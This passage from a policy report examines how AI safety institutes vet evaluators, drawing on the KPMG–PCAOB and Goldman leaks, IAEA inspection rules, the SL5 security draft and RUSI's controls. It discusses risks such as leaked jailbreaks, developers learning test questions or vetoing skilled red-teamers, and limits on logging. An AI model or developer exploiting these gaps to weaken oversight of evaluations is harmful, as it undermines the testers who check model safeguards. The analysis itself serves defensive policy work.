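| David Middendorf | KPMG's national managing partner for audit quality | Jury convicted him in March 2019; a year and a day in prison | Government dropped the case |
| Jeffrey Wada | PCAOB employee | Jury convicted him in March 2019; nine months in prison | Government dropped the case |
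| Cynthia Holder | PCAOB, then KPMG | Pleaded guilty in 2018; eight months in prison | Judge vacated her convictions in March 2024, after she had served her sentence |
| Brian Sweet | PCAOB, then KPMG | Pleaded guilty | Court vacated his conviction |
| Thomas Whittle and David Britt | KPMG | Pleaded guilty | Court vacated their convictions |

The U.S. Department of Justice had called Middendorf and Wada "two links in a chain of corruption". Their convictions later failed on a legal point, not because anyone showed that the leaks had not happened. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held in *Blaszczak* that advance knowledge of an agency's plans for a regulation was not government property. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, the government then conceded that it had not proved the PCAOB's information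 was property either. *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* (Rollins, 2023) reports that the appeals court sent the Middendorf and Wada cases back in December 2023 so that the lower court could dismiss the charges.

Holder had also pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a charge that the ruling did not affect. The judge vacated that conviction too, because he thought it unfair to leave her worse off than her co-defendants for having pleaded guilty. KPMG had paid the SEC a $50 million civil penalty in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating by staff on training exams.

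Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a background check would have identified Holder, Sweet or Wada as a risk. Holder's recusal also failed, since she could evidently still get the information. The case also shows that a former employee can remain a danger while a friend still works at the organisation. A testing institute would be safer removing a departing evaluator's access to the relevant systems than relying on a promise to stay out of the work.

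The collapse of the prosecutions matters to CAISI because its own test questions and plans, like the PCAOB's lists, have no obvious market value, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that they are property. A developer's safeguard design is different because it belongs to a company and may be a trade secret. The appeals court's ruling binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but defendants elsewhere would probably cite it.

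KPMG didn't know which audits the board would choose, whereas an AI company knows which model an institute is testing because it supplied the model. The company would gain more from learning the questions. It also has less to fear from a bad result, because the PCAOB can punish a firm, while AISI and CAISI cannot. The motive to cheat is therefore probably weaker for now. That motive would grow if governments began to make a model's release depend on the result.

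### The bank examiner at Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal was a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, where he helped advise banks, including one he had examined. He obtained confidential supervisory documents from Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, and Goldman staff used some of the material. Goldman discovered this within months, reported it to the authorities and dismissed Bansal and his supervisor.

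The firm paid far more than the two men did:

- New York's Department of Financial Services fined Goldman $50 million in October 2015. Goldman also accepted a three-year ban on consulting work that would require the department's confidential information.
- The Federal Reserve Board fined Goldman another $36.3 million in August 2016.
- Bansal pleaded guilty to theft of government property, a misdemeanour. A judge gave him two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine.
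- Gross pleaded guilty to the same offence. He received a year's probation, 200 hours of community service and a $2,000 fine.

The New York Fed had told Bansal that, for a period after he left, he could not work on matters involving the bank he had examined. Goldman knew about the restriction, according to the state regulator, and put him to work on that bank anyway. DSIT's conditions on leavers also rely on the new employer to respect them.

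Goldman had a strong reason to report the leak, because regulators could fine it and restrict its business. A developer that hired a former evaluator with a competitor's secrets might face a lawsuit from the competitor, but the institute could not impose an $86 million penalty. The Goldman leak was also easier to prove, because it involved documents. Exit conditions would therefore be weaker in AI testing than the Goldman case suggests.

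### Nuclear inspectors

The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Like AISI, it employs people of many nationalities to examine commercially valuable and dangerous technology that belongs to others. It has no intelligence service to search files on applicants, so it relies heavily on rules that apply after hiring.

The agency's founding statute bars staff from taking instructions from any outside source, including their own governments, and from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information learned at work. Staff also sign a secrecy undertaking that binds them after they leave. The agency can discipline or dismiss someone who breaks it, but cannot imprison them. A former inspector who has gone home may be subject only to the law of their own country, whose government may welcome the leak.

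The agency also limits what laboratories know about the samples they analyse. Inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths to collect traces of uranium or plutonium, then the samples go to laboratories in several countries. The agency labels each sample with a code so that the laboratory does not know which country it came from. AISI's code names for companies and tests serve a similar purpose, although an evaluator can probably guess who made a model after chatting with it for an hour.

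#### A state's right to refuse an inspector

Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA proposes each inspector to the country by name, with their nationality and qualifications. The country has 30 days to accept or refuse, and can withdraw its acceptance later. It need not give a reason for refusing or withdrawing, and if it does either, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its governing board. Countries that have signed a later protocol have three months to object, and if they do not reply, the inspector is approved automatically.

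Countries can abuse their right to reject inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, as its agreement allowed. The International Atomic Energy Agency said it had lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country, including specialists in uranium enrichment.

A similar rule might have helped AISI in June 2026, when the American export order cut off foreigners as a group. If Washington or a developer could object to particular evaluators, the rest of the team could keep working, and someone from a friendly country would not lose access because of citizenship alone. But a developer could also use objections to remove the evaluator who is best at breaking its safeguards. An institute that allowed objections would need to limit their number or require objectors to explain them confidentially to a third party.

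#### Staff on loan from governments

Governments lend specialists to the IAEA and pay for them. Many of these "cost-free experts" work on equipment, software or analysis, and they owe the agency the same confidentiality as other staff. This gives the agency skills it could not otherwise afford, but it also lets people paid by one government see what the agency knows about others.

UNSCOM, the special commission the UN created to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, relied heavily on staff whom governments lent and paid. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the commission of spying, and the reports destroyed what credibility it had left there. Later that year the Security Council set up a successor whose inspectors were UN employees.

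Secondees from AI companies raise a similar problem. The UN's remedy addresses who pays the inspectors, but not the influence of the jobs they hope to return to.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on access. Most countries have accepted IAEA inspections in binding agreements, so a country that dislikes an inspector cannot lawfully shut out the whole agency, whereas a developer can shut out AISI. Nuclear operators can also protect sensitive designs during some visits by covering equipment or steering inspectors around it, because an inspector can often account for the nuclear material without seeing how a machine works. A developer can similarly keep its model's weights out of sight, but it cannot hide the model's dangerous answers, because the evaluator is there to see them.

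## Do the institutes' checks match what their staff can see?

The experience of older organisations suggests saving the deepest vetting for the posts that outsiders are most likely to target. This is hard to apply to AISI because its adverts give the check for a post but few details of what the post-holder will see. The closest published comparison is a scheme for the staff of AI companies. It is stricter than AISI's standard terms, although parts of it would make little sense at an institute that holds no model weights.

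### A five-level scheme for AI companies

The scheme comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a scale that the research organisation RAND devised in 2024. A company at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, working for years with up to $1 billion. It mainly concerns companies that are close to automating their own AI research. The document is a preliminary draft, and the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

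The company gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and reviews the levels each year. A position's level depends on its access to security-critical systems and to "covered models", which the company considers capable enough to need this protection. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

| Level | Vetting | Rescreening | What staff must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
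| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Disclosure form | Every 18 months | Secrecy agreement; monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Between 13 and 18 months | Secrecy agreement; monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Between 13 and 18 months | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Between 13 and 18 months | Two-person approval; notice of travel |
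| SenL-5 (custodians of model weights) | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; post-employment restrictions |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for American security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. At the lowest levels, it runs periodic criminal record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, it closely watches what custodians do on the most restricted systems, and it can suspend anyone's access if warning signs appear.

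The clearest contrast with Britain, where someone with SC clearance can go ten years without a formal review, is how often staff are rescreened. In that time, a company using this scheme would rescreen staff in its least sensitive roles six times and its weight custodians nine times.

Some operations on covered models need approval from two people, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian if the operation involves weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. Any computer that can reach the protected models must be in a hardened area called a Red Zone, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, and the company logs everything an escorted visitor does.

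Post-employment restrictions apply only at SenL-5, and the draft leaves their terms to a separate framework document. Britain's exit rules cover far more people because they apply to every AISI evaluator, but enforcement is weak.

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they list whether private vetting is adequate as an open question. They say companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. The two-person rules are meant partly to limit the damage if vetting misses someone. It is also unresolved how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy law in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring.

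### How would the scheme treat four kinds of evaluator?

The public draft describes the lowest level as ordinary corporate access and the highest as custody of weights. It doesn't say where an outside evaluator would fit, so most of the SL5 levels in the next table are inferences.

The last column uses a simpler proposal that mentions evaluators directly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that AI companies check most foreign staff only for immigration status and against government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for cyber or weapons capabilities, would have their contacts with certain countries reviewed, including regular travel, continuing relationships and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny, based on the guidelines for US security clearances.

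| Role | British check | SL5 level | Simpler proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries an unreleased model with its safeguards on | BPSS, with CTC eligibility preferred (AISI's standard terms) | SenL-2 or SenL-3 (inferred) | Review of foreign contacts |
| Runs cyber tests with safeguards off | BPSS, with CTC eligibility preferred (cyber team's terms); SC if the work regularly needs SECRET material | SenL-3 or SenL-4 (inferred) | Review of foreign contacts, or the strictest scrutiny if the person can switch safeguards off |
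| Holds unpublished jailbreaks and biological test results | SC for a team leader; anything from BPSS to DV for others, depending on the intelligence they see (inferred) | SenL-3 or SenL-4 (inferred) | Review of foreign contacts |
| Has access to model weights | No known AISI post; SC or DV (inferred) | SenL-5 for a custodian; perhaps SenL-4 for someone who only studies the weights (inferred) | The strictest scrutiny if the person could move the weights |

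The British check looks light but defensible for staff who query a safeguarded model. They may learn a launch date or find a jailbreak, but most of what they know loses its value after the model is released. The main omission is a question about foreign contacts, which would be easy to add.

The gap is wider for the cyber tester, because AISI's published minimum check is the same whether or not the model's safeguards are on. It is unclear how many staff test models without full safeguards. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, while SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* says "sometimes". DSIT may vet some of these staff after they start, but the adverts include no commitment to do so.

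The evaluator with jailbreaks and biological results is the hardest to assign to a level. The SL5 levels follow access to models and infrastructure, so they may understate the risk from someone who has lost that access but remembers how to get a weapons recipe. RAND has studied a similar problem with developers' algorithmic insights, meaning their ideas for building better models. It found these harder to protect than weights because they are spread out, and it proposed five security levels for them. A jailbreak that six colleagues know is also spread out, so physical security alone can't contain it.

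The American government is stricter with this role. The TS/SCI clearance that CAISI required of its lead biologist involves deeper checks than any SenL level, because investigators can use government records that a company can't see. Britain may well vet AISI's biology staff as deeply without saying so in its job adverts.

Staff access to model weights would create the biggest mismatch, but this is hypothetical for now. If a developer ever let AISI hold weights, the institute would need deeper vetting, two-person rules and dedicated rooms. DSIT could at least require SC under the existing rule for posts whose holders could do as much damage as someone with access to SECRET material.

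### Do developers vet their own staff more strictly?

AI developers probably vet new hires less deeply than governments vet staff who hold a clearance. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. BPSS covers both, so an AISI evaluator with only BPSS has passed roughly the same check as a typical technology worker, and one with CTC or SC has passed a deeper one. The paper's description applies to technology companies in general, and a frontier developer may do more for its most sensitive posts.

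California law also makes vetting harder for American developers, most of which have their headquarters there. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", according to Just Security. Some companies may therefore skip the check. MI5 does not have this problem, because applicants for British clearances cannot read its files.

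Once staff are hired, developers can monitor them more closely than AISI can. Developers own the servers, so they can record every request that an employee or visiting evaluator sends to a model. AISI can monitor its own computers but depends on the developer to monitor activity on the servers.

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues, published in July 2026, covers AI security as a whole. They drew on interviews and a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. Government-supported background checks for sensitive staff at AI companies ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. The scorers apparently thought the checks were worth the effort, but they put more weight on measures such as sharing information about incidents. With so few people scoring,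 a difference of one or two places means little.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, an AI security company that could gain business from several of the recommendations. Its services include testing and auditing but apparently not vetting, so the conflict of interest matters less here than elsewhere in the paper.

Gekker and colleagues use two examples to show that ordinary checks are too weak, and each suggests a different remedy. North Korean operatives have obtained remote technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, which a better identity check at hiring could stop. Linwei Ding began copying files years after Google hired him, so only later checks or monitoring could have caught him. The agenda calls for both, with repeat checks at intervals and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

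Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could help by either extending full clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts or investigating only selected matters, such as links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. AISI could use the lighter option for its own evaluators, and as part of the government it can get the records much more directly.

### The case that checks are too light

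The best argument for stricter checks in Britain is that the government can search intelligence records. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the SL5 Task Force, doubt private vetting because companies cannot search them. AISI is part of the government, but BPSS leaves those records out, so an evaluator can work on a model without safeguards before anyone has checked their name against MI5's records.

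AISI staff can also learn about more companies than a developer's employees do. An OpenAI engineer may know OpenAI's weaknesses in great detail, but a member of AISI's red team may know how to get past the safeguards of several competing developers. The institute's access broadens with every new model it tests. A foreign intelligence service that could recruit only one person might therefore prefer the evaluator, though this is speculation.

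Governments normally scale checks to the damage a post-holder could do. The United States grades its positions this way, and Britain has a similar rule for posts that could do as much damage as access to SECRET material. On this basis, AISI requires its research leaders to hold SC clearance. But a leader may spend much of the week managing people, while a junior colleague does the work that produces the dangerous result.

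These arguments support checking more people against MI5's records, but not DV for every evaluator. Most evaluators do not see TOP SECRET material, and the state hackers in the SL5 threat model are mainly after weights and research that an institute does not have.

### The case for keeping checks light

Heavier checks would make it harder to hire people who are already scarce. Gekker and colleagues, who favour more vetting, warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, put off talented people and create single points of failure. For example, if only two people at a small institute had the clearance to run a biological test, it would stop when one was ill and the other was on holiday.

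Foreign researchers would be affected most. In 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, cited in Just Security. There is no comparable figure for AISI, but it recruits from the same international market.

Under British residence rules, a researcher who moves from abroad for a two-year AISI contract could finish it before or just as they became eligible for CTC clearance. Officials can make exceptions, but if an institute relied on them for most of its foreign hires, the residence rule would have little effect.

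Vetting can also take much longer than testing a model. DV can take more than six months, while AISI's lighter tests take one or two weeks. AISI published findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have had access for some time before that. In the US, a June executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for access of up to thirty days before release, De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. A six-month DV check would take about six times as long as that.

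This comparison overstates the problem, because a team with clearances can move from one model to the next without new vetting each time. The delay matters mainly for new recruits. If someone on a 24-month contract waited six months for DV, a quarter of the contract would pass before they could do the work. The delay also matters when a model shows an unexpected ability and the institute needs a specialist it has never vetted.

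An institute can deal with much of this by letting recruits start on limited work while the checks continue. The SL5 scheme also allows provisional access if the company adds other controls in the meantime. At AISI, a recruit could start by testing public models and move on to unreleased ones after a records check.

The claim that vetting misses most insiders is a weak argument for light checks. Vetting does miss people who turn after they are checked, and a stricter screen flags many honest people for each dangerous one it catches. But a check for links to foreign intelligence is narrower than a review of someone's whole life, so it should flag fewer honest people over old debts or heavy drinking. MI5 may have no record of someone new to Britain, and a clean result then means little unless an allied government can help.

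### RUSI's controls

Vetting makes an institute less likely to trust the wrong person, and other controls limit what that person can take. In a RUSI study, Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of different kinds of access and proposed controls for each risk, dividing the work between the developer and the evaluator. The table lists some of these controls.

| Risk | Mainly the developer's job | Shared by developer and evaluator |
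|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Watermarked outputs; systems that block exports | Logs of each session; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts |
| Learning how to rebuild the model | Access only to what the test needs; review of query patterns | A ban on collecting answers to train a copy |
| Jailbreaks | An isolated environment for fine-tuning | Time-limited access; agreed rules on disclosure |
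| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting; a deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaks | Security training; a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys; minimal access rights | Monitoring for unusual activity; a security assessment before access begins |
| Access that outlasts the test | Automatic expiry | Regular access reviews; departure checklists; searches for dormant accounts |

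Staff screening is only one item on this list, and the table includes no standard for how deep it should go. Many of these controls apply equally to a British citizen with DV and a recent arrival with BPSS, so an institute can use them without shrinking its pool of recruits.

#### Credentials that expire

Time-limited credentials probably give the most protection for the effort involved. If a login lasts only as long as the test, a thief has a week or two to use it, and a departing employee cannot return to a forgotten account. Expiry causes some inconvenience when a test overruns. It also doesn't stop evaluators from disclosing what they learned while the login worked, so it protects access to a model much better than knowledge of its faults.

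#### Dividing up knowledge

Compartmentation does more than any other control to limit what staff can remember, because it limits what they see. AISI could take it further than its named access lists. For example, a cyber evaluator doesn't need to know how a colleague got a model to discuss anthrax, even if both are testing the same model that week.

In practice, the division would not fully separate what testers know, because a general jailbreak works on many subjects, and the method that produces malware may also produce a weapons recipe. Red teams also improve by comparing notes. If they are separated, two people may spend days finding the same weakness, which is a serious loss when a test lasts one or two weeks. It makes more sense to restrict the results, such as the recipe itself, than the techniques that testers need to share.

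#### Who should keep the logs?

Logs make leaks easier to investigate and may discourage them. Just Security argues that AI companies should record what staff ask a model and what it answers, because a model can generate sensitive information that no stored file contains. An evaluator's session with a model without safeguards can also generate such information.

But a developer that fully logs a government test gets a copy of the questions, which is why AISI wants developers to promise not to log what evaluators type. A developer that honours this promise can't spot an evaluator misusing the model. The institute could resolve this by keeping the full logs itself and having a security officer outside the testing team review them. The developer would see only the number and timing of requests, which might be enough to reveal someone copying the model through bulk queries.

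The security officer would then have a record of every jailbreak the institute had found, and so would need some of the most thorough vetting of any staff member.

### Cleared teams inside open institutes

An institute could keep most of its jobs open and create a small team with high clearances for the most dangerous work. CAISI has moved in this direction. It requires TS/SCI clearance for its lead biologist and a senior cyber specialist, but apparently not for every researcher. The framework De Mooy describes would go further by putting an intelligence agency in charge, and the NSA's staff normally hold high clearances.

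The institutes could split staff by task. The open team would look for ways past a model's safeguards using questions that are forbidden but not very dangerous, such as how to pick a particular lock. The cleared team would then try the successful methods on weapons questions, and only its members would see the answers. Someone with only a BPSS check could still leak the jailbreak, but not the weapons answers or the intelligence used to judge them.

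Just Security recommends a similar division for a different reason. Under American weapons export rules, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so it suggests that companies may have to keep some employees away from tests that try to elicit weapons information. It recommends this over barring them from models altogether. For an institute with staff of several nationalities, the narrower restriction is much less harmful.

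A cleared team would have its own drawbacks. Its members could not freely explain their conclusions to colleagues, so the open team might keep working on a problem that the cleared team had already solved. The person best at breaking safeguards may have arrived in Britain too recently to join. The public would also learn less, because classified work is harder to publish. These drawbacks seem acceptable for biological and chemical weapons, where the answers stay dangerous for years and few people need them. They are harder to justify for cyber tests, where AISI needs many testers and much of what they find goes out of date quickly.

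### Evaluators inside the developer

A developer can have evaluators work inside the company instead of sending them a model. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. It is not yet clear whether these evaluators will include staff from government institutes, or how much they will be able to see.

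Embedding evaluators with a developer protects some secrets well. Transcripts and internal documents can stay on the developer's computers, where the developer monitors any copying. Embedding could also make it safer to let evaluators look inside a model, because the weights would never leave the building. An evaluator who spends six months at one company also learns less about its competitors than someone at AISI who tests all of their models.

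A developer that adopted the SL5 scheme might have to embed evaluators. Thiergart and colleagues would keep covered models on a network with no outside connections, so AISI could not query one over the internet before its release. The institute would have to send people or connect a room built to the same standard. Visitors without SenL-5 would need an escort from the company. This would protect the weights, but company staff would be watching the evaluators test the company's model.

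Embedding gives the developer more influence over who does the testing. The developer would probably want to approve each visitor and could turn away someone who was too good at finding faults. It might apply its own commercial checks, which at many companies are no deeper than BPSS, or ask for a government clearance that a recent immigrant can't get. A British evaluator posted to San Francisco could also face restrictions under the deemed-export rules.

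What evaluators remember remains a problem, because an embedded evaluator may understand the company's safeguards better than anyone at AISI does and can still leave for a competitor. The host company is also a likely next employer, and an evaluator who works alongside its engineers every day and hopes to join them may hesitate to write a damaging report. Short postings would reduce this conflict of interest, but more people would then know how the safeguards work.
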